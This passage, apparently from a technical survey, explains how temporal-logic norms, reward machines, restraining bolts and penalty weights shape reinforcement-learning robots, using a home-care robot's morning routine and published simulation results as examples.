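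They also tested a hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each move between memory states and a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. It often learns faster at first, but each skill is trained to finish its own part as soon as possible. In the office, the robot therefore goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter.

A third method, reward shaping, adds small rewards for progress through the machine without changing the best policy. It helped counterfactual learning in the simple grid worlds but not in the continuous environments.

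Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in several simulations:

- **The office.** The robot had four delivery and patrol tasks. Over 60 runs, counterfactual learning quickly found optimal policies and clearly outperformed ordinary learning on the combined states. The hierarchical method started faster but settled on slightly worse policies.
- **A Minecraft-like world.** There were ten crafting tasks on ten random maps. To make a bridge, the agent needs iron and wood in either order and must then use a factory. Ordinary learning made almost no headway because the rewards were so rare.
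- **A two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah.** It earned 1,000 points for each lap between two points within 1,000 steps. Counterfactual learning reached an average of 9 laps and the hierarchical method about 6, because it ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot. Ordinary learning was no better than random even after 30 million steps.
- **A longer run past five markers.** The hierarchical method did best here, finishing in under 90 steps. Counterfactual learning took 120 in some runs and was unreliable.

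Both of the faster learners need more computation per step. Of the tasks tested, the lap task is the closest to a speed reward with a rule about order. The robot is under time pressure, but it gains nothing by visiting the points in the wrong order, because a lap counts only if the robot alternates between them. The experiments show that a reward machine makes such tasks much easier to learn. They don't test a case like the morning routine, in which the wrong order also completes the tasks and saves time.

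### Rules that were not in the training

A policy trained with one automaton follows one set of rules. If the family drops the shower rule, the robot may need retraining. Much of the recent work aims for a single policy that takes a temporal-logic formula as an instruction and follows it without further training, even if it has never encountered that formula before. (Someone still has to translate "pills after breakfast" into a formula.)

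*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier approaches and their weaknesses. LTL2Action rewrites the formula after each event to keep only what remains to be done. After the shower, ♢(s ∧ ♢(b ∧ ♢m)) becomes ♢(b ∧ ♢m), and after breakfast it becomes ♢m. A neural network takes the current formula as input, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when nothing remains. The method can't handle "never enter the bedroom", because that instruction is never finished. DeepLTL handles such rules by converting the formula into an automaton and looking for sequences of events to reach and avoid. However, it has to build the whole automaton and go through all the successful paths, which takes too much computation for complicated instructions.

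Abate and colleagues combine the two ideas. They use a newer translation that labels each automaton state with formulas for what remains to be done, and they give those labels to the policy. The robot can also build the automaton one state at a time, so most of it need never be built. This eases the problem of multiplying states, at least when the robot acts. They report better results than earlier methods in various simulated domains, including on instructions too complex for those methods.

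*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the instruction into subgoals and deals with only one at a time. Each subgoal consists of something to reach and things to avoid. For ¬m U b, the robot has to reach the end of breakfast and avoid giving a reminder until then. If a subgoal takes too long, the robot switches to another that would also satisfy the instruction.

Guo and colleagues treat the part to avoid as a hard constraint, because once the robot has given an early reminder, nothing it does later can make the formula true. In training, the robot pursues the subgoal quickly only where it can do so without a violation. Where a violation is unavoidable, the robot tries to keep it small. They argue that the common alternative, a bonus for success and a penalty at the end for failure, works badly when progress and safety conflict. Their example is driving, where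 the goal is to arrive sooner but the car has to obey the speed limit.

The two groups disagree about whether to plan one subgoal at a time. Guo and colleagues found that it worked better than giving the policy a whole sequence. Abate and colleagues object that it can be shortsighted. A warehouse robot told to approach a shelf and then pick up a hammer may go to the wrong shelf if it considers only the first step. For the morning routine, I think shortsightedness would usually delay the robot by minutes without breaking the order, because each subgoal comes with its own list of things to avoid. Neither group tested anything like a morning routine. Guo and colleagues used navigation tasks, and in a typical test by Abate and colleagues, a robot moves between coloured zones on a flat surface.

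### Rules without an end

Instructions such as "never enter the bedroom" and "keep watering the plants" have no natural end, unlike a robot's morning tasks, which take an hour or so. Formulas are harder to turn into rewards when runs are infinite.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that discounted rewards fail even for "eventually b". For example, a robot might have two ways to fetch a prescription. The quick way works immediately with probability 0.95 and otherwise fails for good. The slow way takes 20 steps but always works. The slow way is better if the only goal is to get the prescription eventually. But with a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.99, the quick way is worth 0.95 and the slow way only about 0.82. A discount factor of 0.999 would fix this case, but not one in which the slow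 way takes 100 steps.

Their theorem shows that whatever discounted reward the designer chooses before knowing the transition probabilities, some probabilities make the wrong policy optimal. Extra memory doesn't help, because the proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history. The same result holds for rules of the form "never do this".

Averaging the reward over an endless run, without discounting, works better. Alur and colleagues showed that this is enough for simple "eventually" and "never" rules, but left open whether it could work for all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a faithful translation exists for all of LTL if the reward comes from a reward machine, but not if the reward has no memory. The paper's example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit makes no difference to the average over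 an endless drive, so without memory a car that never stops for petrol does just as well. The general translation has to keep track of which transitions the robot has seen, which makes the machine exponentially large. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, the machine can be no larger than the automaton for the rule.

A correct translation still doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the rule in a reasonable time. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after an amount of experience fixed in advance for formulas with a finite horizon, but not for those with an infinite horizon. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) provides a guarantee for infinite runs, but its algorithm needs an additional parameter that describes the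 environment.

Another option is to change the logic. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies a version of LTL with discounted temporal operators. If all the operators share the same discount factor, a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards captures the meaning exactly. The drawback is that discounting changes "eventually" to mean "preferably soon".

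None of this is a serious obstacle for the home-care robot, as long as the morning must end by a fixed time and the designer doesn't discount future rewards. If the robot loses 1 point the first time it breaks the medication rule and nothing otherwise, its expected loss equals the probability that it breaks the rule.

### Has she finished breakfast?

All of these methods require a way to detect which events have occurred. Toro Icarte and colleagues define reward machines over events that the agent can detect. Guo and colleagues assume a known labelling function, and note that an agent with only "blue" sensors can't learn to find a green region. The programmer supplies the labels in a simulation, but for a robot in a kitchen, someone has to build a detector for events such as "breakfast finished". That detector could be wrong, because a resident who has put down her spoon may still want more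 toast.

If the detector misses the end of breakfast, the automaton stays in "waiting", and the robot either withholds a reminder that is due or loses points for giving it. If the detector reports the end of breakfast too early, the automaton moves to "cleared" and stays there. The robot can then give the reminder while she is still eating, but the training records will show that it kept the rule.

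A speed reward can make the second kind of mistake more common. Suppose the detector treats an empty table as the sign that breakfast is over. The robot can then finish sooner by clearing her plate after five minutes. No increase in the penalty would stop this, because the automaton never enters "broken". A safer sign would be one the robot can't produce by itself, such as her saying that she has finished.

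## How are permissions, exceptions and broken rules written down?

The automaton for early medication has a memory state called "broken". If "no reminder before breakfast" is written as a plain constraint, it doesn't specify what the robot should do after entering that state. The resident still needs breakfast and a shower, and someone may have to find out whether she has already swallowed the pill.

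*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) explains how norms differ from ordinary constraints. A norm can be broken, may apply only under certain conditions and may be overridden by another norm, and breaking it may create a further duty. For example, a fasting day suspends the medication rule, and an early reminder might create a duty to tell a carer.

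### Can temporal logic state a duty?

Deontic logic writes O*α* for "*α* is obligatory" and P*α* for "*α* is permitted". Logicians usually define permission as the absence of a contrary duty, so P*α* means ¬O¬*α*. Temporal logic has no such symbols, and its formulas only describe what happens. But its operators □ ("always") and ♢ ("eventually") are related in the same way as O and P, since ♢*α* means ¬□¬*α*, which makes it tempting to write duties with □ and permissions with ♢.

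Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, shows how this goes wrong, using a fictional privacy act with three rules:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected information before looking at it makes up for collecting it.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company has no court order, collects both personal and medical information, and then destroys the personal information unread. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, and all of them considered the collection of medical information illegal. Yet the formulas classify the company as compliant. The third rule becomes "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". This is true whatever else the company does, because it did collect personal information,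 so breaking the first rule in effect counts as having permission.

The same could happen in a household. Suppose the robot may enter the bedroom only when the resident calls, an apology makes up for entering uncalled, and the robot may open the wardrobe only if it is allowed in the room. A robot that enters uncalled, opens the wardrobe and apologizes would satisfy the formulas.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, not temporal logic. They describe directly which runs comply, which comply weakly (every illegal collection is later made up for) and which are violations. With *C* for a court order, *A* and *D* for collecting personal and medical information, and *B* for destroying it, the violations are

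♢(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬♢B)))

The formula is true if, at some point, there is no court order and the company either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The formula correctly classifies the company's conduct as a violation.

Governatori had already conceded that only one particular translation fails. He objects to listing the good and bad runs because people must first work out which norms apply and when, which leaves none of the legal reasoning to the logic. This is a serious drawback for a statute book, but less serious for a household with a dozen rules, where someone can go through the cases by hand. Neufeld and colleagues accept both points. They agree that no formula of temporal logic expresses the notion of obligation, and they use formulas to describe when someone has broken an obligation.

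### Restraining bolts

Their method builds on *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018). The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that owners fit to droids to limit what the droids can do. Here, a *restraining bolt* is a set of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward that the robot receives when the formula is true. The bolt has its own sensors, and the robot receives from it only the extra reward and the current states of the bolt's automata.

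One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the people and the refreshments are, and earns a reward for each delivery. It can't tell people apart or remember who has had what, so without the bolt it learns to bring one item to anybody by the shortest path. The bolt adds the rules that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. To apply them, it keeps track of each person's identity, age and items received. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of training.

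The separation is useful for home robots because the same bolt can work with different machines. De Giacomo and colleagues showed this in the video game Breakout, where two agents with different abilities both learned to follow a rule that they must clear the columns of bricks from left to right. However, the method doesn't guarantee that a robot will obey, even after training. The bolt's rewards must also be large enough compared with the robot's own, and De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

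### Why paying for compliance can backfire

Many norms are conditional. "If she calls, answer" is true on any morning when she doesn't call. A restraining bolt that rewards the robot whenever the formula is true will reward it at every step where it hasn't broken the rule, even if she never calls. Suppose the robot loses 1 point a minute for time but gains 2 for every minute in which it has kept the rule. It then gains a net point for every minute of delay, so it scores highest by never finishing its task.

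Neufeld and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles, and they give a small worked example. A merchant earns 50 points for each load of wood or ore and another 100 for delivering it to market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays *r* points for every step without a violation. The merchant starts in an area with bandits and has three main options:

- Fight its way out, leave the wood and deliver only the ore.
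- Fight its way out and deliver both.
- Keep trying to escape, which never works, and collect *r* at each step until the fifteenth failure ends the run with a loss of 50.

With a discount factor of 0.9, no value of *r* makes the merchant both leave the wood alone and leave the bandits, because the first requires *r* to be above about 103 and the second requires it to be below about 60.

De Giacomo and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by ending each attempt once the formula was satisfied. Their method also lets a designer give the reward only at the end. But a single late reward can be hard to learn from, as Tomic and colleagues showed with a simulated shopper.

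Neufeld and colleagues instead use a *normative restraining bolt*, which contains specifications of violations. The robot loses points when one of these specifications becomes true, but earns nothing for avoiding violations. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed a duty as something whose neglect leads to a sanction.

### Formulas for common norms

Neufeld and colleagues give standard formulas for three kinds of duty and for permissions. In the table, *β* is the event that triggers the norm, *α* is what the norm requires, and *δ* is the deadline or end point.

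| Norm | Formula | Household example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate duty | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) | When she calls, answer at once | −p |
| Duty with a deadline | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After breakfast, give the reminder before ten o'clock | −p |
| Duty to maintain a state | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | From when she enters the shower until she is out, stay within earshot | −p |
| Permission as an exception | ♢(β ∧ β₂ ∧ ¬α) | When she calls but a visitor is asleep (β₂), the robot may stay silent | +p |

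The formula for the deadline is true if the robot gives no reminder between the end of breakfast and ten o'clock. The formula for the shower is true if the robot goes out of earshot before she comes out.

For the first two kinds of duty, the automaton restarts after a violation, as it did for the medication rule. For a duty to maintain a condition, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation. The robot therefore loses points at every step out of earshot until it comes back.

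The task reward still has to make serving breakfast worthwhile, because otherwise the robot could avoid a late reminder by never serving breakfast.

### The fasting day

Let *f* be true throughout a fasting day. The simplest way to write the exception is to add "and it is not a fasting day" to the violation specification for early medication:

(¬b) U (m ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬f)

Governatori describes the same procedure for letting one rule override another. The exception's condition goes into the general rule with a "not" in front.

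Alternatively, a designer using Neufeld and colleagues' method can leave the general rule unchanged and add a second formula, (¬b) U (m ∧ ¬b ∧ f), with a positive reward equal in size to the penalty. If the penalty is 6, the robot loses 6 points for an early reminder on any day, but earns 6 back if it is a fasting day.

A separate exception is easier to switch on and off. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) gave the merchant permission to take one load of wood, starting after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. It had learned a separate value estimate for each norm, so it didn't need retraining when the permission took effect.

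But the designer has to keep track of separate exceptions. If they later raise the penalty to 18 points and forget to raise the exception to match, the robot loses 12 points for a permitted reminder. Overlapping exceptions are worse, because their points add up. Suppose a doctor's instruction to take the pill early is a second exception, also worth 6 points. If the instruction falls on a fasting day, an early reminder loses 6 points and earns 12, so the robot gains 6 points by giving one. The designer can avoid this by writing a single exception for "fasting day or doctor's instruction".

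Neither version completes the specification for a fasting day. The robot still earns its usual reward for preparing breakfast, so the designer has to make that task conditional as well. If the pill is due after sunset that day, the household needs another precedence rule, with sunset in place of breakfast.

### After an early reminder

A *contrary-to-duty rule* states what to do once another rule has been broken. Such rules have troubled logicians since 1963, when the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example in which a man called Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. Jones doesn't go. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that standard deontic logic then implies both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to.

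That paper avoids the contradiction by treating norms as constraints that can be pre-empted. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead lets a rule produce a duty only if the duty is consistent with the facts. It also discusses a similar-looking case that involves an exception: you ought not to kill a dog, but you ought to if it is attacking a child. Someone who kills the attacking dog has done nothing wrong, whereas Jones has neglected a duty even if he correctly says nothing. A robot's penalty for breaking the original rule should therefore be cancelled when an exception applies, but kept when a contrary-to-duty rule applies.

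Suppose the household decides that if the robot gives a reminder too early, it must tell her carer within ten minutes. Let *k* be true when the robot tells the carer, and *t* when the ten minutes are up. The violation specification for this second rule is

(¬b) U (m ∧ ¬b ∧ (¬k U t))

It is true if the robot gives a reminder before breakfast and then doesn't tell the carer before the time runs out. (With the fasting-day exception, it also needs ¬f next to ¬b inside the brackets.)

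Suppose the robot loses 6 points for giving the reminder early and another 4 if it then keeps quiet about it, while telling the carer takes two minutes and loses it 2 points. After an early reminder, the robot loses 8 points if it tells the carer and 10 if it doesn't, so it tells her. If a single formula required both "no early reminder" and "if there is one, tell the carer", the robot would have no reason to tell her, because the formula would already be false and telling her couldn't make it true.

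Governatori treats a violation that someone has made up for as legal but less than ideal. Copying this into the reward by giving back the 6 points when the robot tells the carer would be a mistake. The robot would then lose only the two minutes the message takes, so it would give an early reminder whenever that saved more than two minutes.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty rule with a merchant that should stay out of dangerous areas, but give up its goods if bandits attack it there. The penalties were 5 points for entering and 120 for not giving up the goods. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area on the map, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second one, although crossing it would have brought in more resources. This required resetting the automaton, because otherwise the merchant would have lost the same points whether or not it entered the second area.

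In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) moved to a harder setting, the arcade game Pac-Man, and used neural networks instead of tables of values. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 200 for eating a ghost. Agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. A ban on eating ghosts reduced this to less than 0.01, but the average score fell from about 1,490 to between 840 and 870.

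They then added permission to eat blue ghosts. One learning method made full use of it and ate a forbidden ghost only about once in 19 games. The other ate fewer than half as many blue ghosts, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

The most complicated set of norms combined the ban on eating ghosts with a duty to eat one before reaching 100 points, and a contrary-to-duty rule to skip a turn after eating one. The agents ate about one ghost per game and almost always skipped the next turn, even though they lost a point by waiting. This is encouraging for robots that are rewarded for speed. However, these agents received a list of relevant facts about the game. When agents had to learn from images of the screen instead, training failed for every set of norms that combined the ban with the duty.

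### Lingering over coffee

The permission to let her linger over her coffee doesn't fit the formula for exceptions, because no norm requires her to finish quickly and so there is no penalty to cancel. If the household had a rule that the routine must end by nine, the permission could suspend that rule, but the robot would still lose a point for every minute she sits there. If clearing her cup makes her get up ten minutes sooner, the robot loses 10 fewer points and breaks no rule.

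One solution is to pause the robot's time penalty while she drinks her coffee, up to a limit the household chooses to represent "a bit", such as 20 minutes. The state then needs a timer. If the designer discounts future rewards, the discounting has to pause too, or the robot will still have an incentive to reach the remaining tasks sooner.

Stopping the clock makes the robot indifferent to how long she takes, as long as it has nothing else to do. If it can wash the dishes while the clock is stopped, it benefits when she takes longer and might try to prolong her coffee by offering refills.

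The other solution is a duty not to hurry her. Let *c* be true when the robot serves the coffee, *e* when she has finished, *t* when the 20 minutes are up, and *h* whenever the robot clears the cup or prompts her to move on. The violation specification is that of a duty to maintain a state:

♢(c ∧ (¬(e ∨ t) U h))

If the robot still loses points for every minute she takes, the penalty for hurrying her has to exceed all the points that hurrying her could save. The formula also covers only the kinds of hurrying that someone thought to include in *h*. The robot might learn to serve a smaller cup or let the coffee cool so that she drinks it faster.

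Stopping the clock removes the incentive for all of these tricks, so it seems the better starting point. The duty is still worth adding if the household wants her left in peace, because a robot whose reward is the same either way might still clear the cup.

### On most days

The expectation that breakfast follows the shower "on most days" could mean at least three things.

A rule that the shower comes first on "most" mornings could be written as a probability for each morning. Makarova and Abbas state norms in a logic that allows probability thresholds, so a designer could require the shower to come first with probability at least 0.7. They acknowledge that a threshold can seem arbitrary. Engineers, they say, often derive one from the failure rates of components, but a family has no such figures for setting a threshold for "most".

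Makarova and Abbas also consider only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. If nothing about the morning is random, such a policy puts the shower first with probability 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.7 has the same effect as "always". The threshold allows some freedom only if circumstances vary. For example, if someone else is in the bathroom on 20% of mornings, the robot can serve breakfast first on those days and still put the shower first with probability 0.8.

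A second reading is a quota, such as at least five mornings a week. A probability for each morning doesn't guarantee this. If the robot puts the shower first with probability 5/7 each day, independently of the other days, it will miss the quota in about 32% of weeks.

To enforce the quota, the robot has to track how many exceptions it has used and what day of the week it is. The state then has to include up to 21 combinations of count and day (three counts times seven days), and training has to cover whole weeks instead of single mornings. The robot loses points only from the third exception onwards, and doing breakfast first saves five minutes even on an ordinary day. It will therefore use both penalty-free exceptions every week, so "most days" becomes exactly five. It may keep them for mornings when the bathroom is occupied, but if it still has two left on Saturday, it will use them that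 weekend.

The third reading is a long-run average, with the shower first on at least 70% of all mornings. This needs no weekly counter, but it allows long runs of exceptions. For example, seven weeks with the shower first followed by three weeks with breakfast first would meet the target.

"On most days" often means "unless there is a reason not to", so the family may not have had a number in mind. If so, a robot that uses up its quota of exceptions on an ordinary Sunday breaks the rule. It would be more accurate to write the shower rule without a threshold and list the reasons as exceptions, such as a visitor in the bathroom or a resident who wakes up hungry. The list will probably be incomplete at first, but the family can see which reasons are missing.

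## How large must a penalty be, and which norm wins when two conflict?

After a family lists its rules and the reasons for setting them aside, someone has to decide how many points the robot loses for breaking each rule. For the 45-minute morning, the penalty had to be above 5 on an ordinary day and above 17 with a visitor in the bathroom. Both figures follow from one general condition, under which the penalty sometimes has to be much larger than the norm's importance would suggest.

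### What the penalty has to outweigh

Let T(π) be the expected task reward under a policy π, and D(π) the expected number of violations. If the robot loses w points for each violation, its expected total is T(π) − w·D(π). Call the policy that the designer wants π*. It has the fewest expected violations, and the highest task reward of all the policies with that few. A rival policy ρ with more violations scores lower than π* only if

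w > [T(ρ) − T(π*)] / [D(ρ) − D(π*)]

The numerator is the task reward the robot would gain by switching to the rival, and the denominator is the number of extra violations. The weight w must exceed the largest of these ratios across all rivals. On an ordinary morning, starting with breakfast saves 5 minutes and adds one violation, which gives a ratio of 5. Starting with the medication saves 7 minutes but adds two violations, which gives a ratio of 3.5.

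The ratio can become very large when a shortcut only occasionally leads to a violation. Suppose the robot can save a minute each morning by bringing the pillbox on the breakfast tray instead of making a second trip, but on 1% of mornings the resident then takes her pill before eating. The shortcut saves one minute a day and adds 0.01 expected violations, so the weight has to be above 1/0.01 = 100. At a risk of 0.1%, it would have to be above 1,000.

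Rare circumstances don't have this effect if the robot can recognize them. Suppose a visitor is in the bathroom on 1% of mornings, and the robot serves breakfast first only on those mornings. It saves an average of 0.17 minutes and adds 0.01 violations a day, so the ratio is still 17. With the pillbox, the robot takes the shortcut every day because it can't tell in advance which day will go wrong.

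Each norm needs its own weight. If a norm has a weight of 100, the robot will spend up to 100 minutes preventing a single violation that would otherwise be certain. This may be right when the norm is to eat before taking a pill that is hard on an empty stomach, but it would be absurd for the order of shower and breakfast.

The size of each penalty needs to be calculated, because large penalties magnify the effect of mistakes in detecting violations. Suppose the sensors wrongly record a violation for 2% of correct reminders. With a penalty weight of 1,000, the robot loses an average of 20 points for each correct reminder. If a reminder earns 10 points, the robot earns the most reward by never giving one.

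Sometimes no penalty is large enough to remove the risk entirely. Suppose the robot can pass a sleeping visitor at any speed, and saving x minutes wakes the visitor with probability x². If the penalty for waking the visitor has weight w, the robot's expected net gain is x − wx², which is highest at x = 1/(2w). This is above zero for every finite w, so the robot always takes some risk. With a weight of 100, though, it saves only 0.3 seconds and wakes the visitor about once in 40,000 passes, which few families would mind.

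### Computing the smallest weight

The morning routine has six possible orders, so a designer can work out every ratio by hand. But a robot with 1,000 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds a sufficient weight without comparing every policy.

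They demonstrate it with a small game about litter. Two agents walk across a grid to their destinations, and garbage blocks the path of the agent on the left. It can throw the garbage aside, possibly hitting the other agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. To reward speed, the game gives it 20 points on arrival and deducts 1 for each step before that. Separately, it loses 10 ethical points for hitting the other agent and earns 10 for using the bin. The other agent's behaviour is fixed.

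The algorithm first computes the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are each best for at least one choice of weights. In this game, the relevant part of the hull contains only three policies. The algorithm then selects the one with the best ethical values and finds the weights for which that policy has the highest total of any policy.

| Behaviour | Task value | Value for harm | Value for using the bin | Best when the ethical weight is |
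|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Each limit is again the task value lost divided by the ethical value gained. Avoiding the other agent lowers the task value by 2.4 and raises the ethical value by 10, so the limit is 0.24. Using the bin lowers the task value by another 1.68 and raises the ethical value by another 2.4, so the limit is 0.7.

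Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, simplify the last step. When all the ethical points form a single sum, the algorithm only needs to compare the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical values. The ratio increases along the hull towards the ethical end, so the last comparison gives the largest ratio. In this version, using the bin has an ethical value of 0.24 instead of 2.4, and the required weight is 7 instead of 0.7. A weight therefore means little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

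They then trained the agent with a weight slightly above the minimum, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. After fewer than 1,500 attempts, the agent settled on taking the garbage to the bin.

This experiment confirms a theorem in a very small world, and applying the method to a home would be harder. Computing the hull requires a model of what each action leads to. If the model of the morning routine left out visitors, the algorithm would calculate, correctly for that model, that any weight above 5 is enough, and the robot would still serve breakfast first when the bathroom was occupied.

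The theorem also assumes that some policy is best on every ethical count. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this assumption to the principle that "ought" implies "can". The assumption fails when norms conflict. If the family wants breakfast served by 8:30 and a visitor stays in the bathroom until 8:40, the robot has to serve breakfast late or serve it before the shower.

### From a ranking to weights

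A family might find it easier to rank norms by importance than to choose penalties. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any ranking of aims in a finite MDP, there are weights that give the highest total to the policy that is best under that ranking. Skalse and Abate's result about priorities still holds, because it concerns the order of all policies, not just which one comes first.

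One example is a simulated car that should put safety first, then comfort, then reaching its destination. The car earns 14 points for arriving and loses 1 at every other step. It also loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area. The policy with the highest task value scores 10 on the task, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety. The policy that follows the ranking avoids all pedestrians and bumps and scores 6 on the task. The algorithm returned weights of 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, even though safety ranks higher.

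The computation becomes much slower as the number of aims grows. In an artificial grid world with seven positions along each dimension and one dimension per aim, the algorithm took about 6 seconds for four aims, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Computing the hull took almost all of this time. If the family changes only the order of its priorities, the robot can reuse the hull and find new weights in a fraction of a second.

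*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and shows that the car learns different behaviour when the order of its values changes.

### Ordered normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues apply this method to norms written in temporal logic. Their earlier restraining bolts required someone to choose the penalties by trial and error. With an *ordered normative restraining bolt*, the designer supplies violation specifications and a ranking, and an algorithm works out the penalties:

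1. **One objective per norm.** The designer combines the automaton for each norm with the MDP. Each norm has a separate reward of −1 for every violation and 0 otherwise. The ordinary task reward is one more objective, with its weight fixed at 1.
2. **A ranking.** The robot should break the top norm as rarely as possible. Among the policies that are equally good at this, it should choose those that break the next norm as rarely as possible, and so on.
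3. **Convex hull value iteration.** Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, the best total that the robot can still collect from there, and repeatedly updates it from the numbers for the states that can follow. The convex hull version keeps several lists of numbers for each state. Each list contains the expected violations of every norm and the expected task reward under one policy. The algorithm discards any list that would not be the best for any choice of positive weights.
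4. **A linear program.** The ranking determines which of the remaining lists is the best. A linear program, a standard way to minimize a sum under a set of linear inequalities, then finds the smallest penalties for which this list scores higher than all the others.

Any policy that is optimal with these penalties also follows the ranking, so the robot can learn by ordinary Q-learning, with a separate value estimate for each norm.

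Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on their simulated merchant. The merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset after leaving home, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. These conflict because the merchant can't reach the market without crossing a dangerous area.

The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area and reached the market in time. It avoided a second dangerous area even though the route through it offered more resources. Computing the two penalties took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory, which is a lot for a small grid problem.

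The less important norm has the larger penalty, which may seem wrong. Neufeld and colleagues don't discuss this, but comparing the merchant's route with two alternatives shows the likely reason. The comparison uses r₁ for the penalty for missing the market and r₂ for the penalty for entering a dangerous area, and it ignores discounting.

- **Crossing both dangerous areas** brings in extra resources worth G points but adds one more violation. To prevent this, r₂ must be greater than G.
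- **Staying near home** avoids the dangerous area, but the merchant misses the market and loses the M points it would have earned from the trip. To prevent this, r₁ must be greater than r₂ − M.

The penalty for danger has to outweigh the extra resources without help from the task reward. The merchant already has a reason to go to the market, so the penalty for missing it only has to make up the difference. If a designer swapped 15.5 and 57.5 to give the more important norm the larger penalty, the merchant would probably walk into the second dangerous area.

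Penalties also depend on which other norms apply. When Neufeld and colleagues repeated their test of the merchant's contrary-to-duty rule, the computed penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping the goods, compared with the 5 and 120 they had chosen by hand. The penalty for entering may be much lower than 57.5 because a merchant that must give up its goods gains little by crossing. They also forced the merchant to move towards the market in this test.

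To suspend a norm, the designer needs to rerun at most the linear program, which is the quick part of the computation. Adding a norm is harder because it changes the states and requires a new hull, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this requires heavy computation.

A strict ban can also keep an agent from doing its job. When the merchant's only norm was the ban on dangerous areas, it learned to obey the ban but circled near its home until time ran out. A home-care robot would have the same problem if its top norm were never to enter the bathroom while the resident is there, because it couldn't help her in and out of the shower.

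### Breaking the least important norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, start from the assumption that a robot often can't keep all its norms. Their example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms, which they weight by hand:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't interrupt people who are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
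| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

At each step, the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm leaves its automaton in its current state and incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The robot chooses the policy with the lowest expected penalty, using a discount factor of 0.99. It has no separate task reward because cleaning is itself one of the norms, but a designer could add a reward that is used only to choose among the remaining actions.

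In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot. Waiting three steps for it to evaporate incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while vacuuming it would incur at least 200. The robot therefore waits, and cleans the other room if that room needs cleaning.

In the next scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and the robot cannot warn anyone. The person in the home enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step would carry an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it is 200, so the robot cleans it up despite the damage.

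Finally, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. It takes one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance they will still be talking. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass on the floor forever, which adds a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is lower than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

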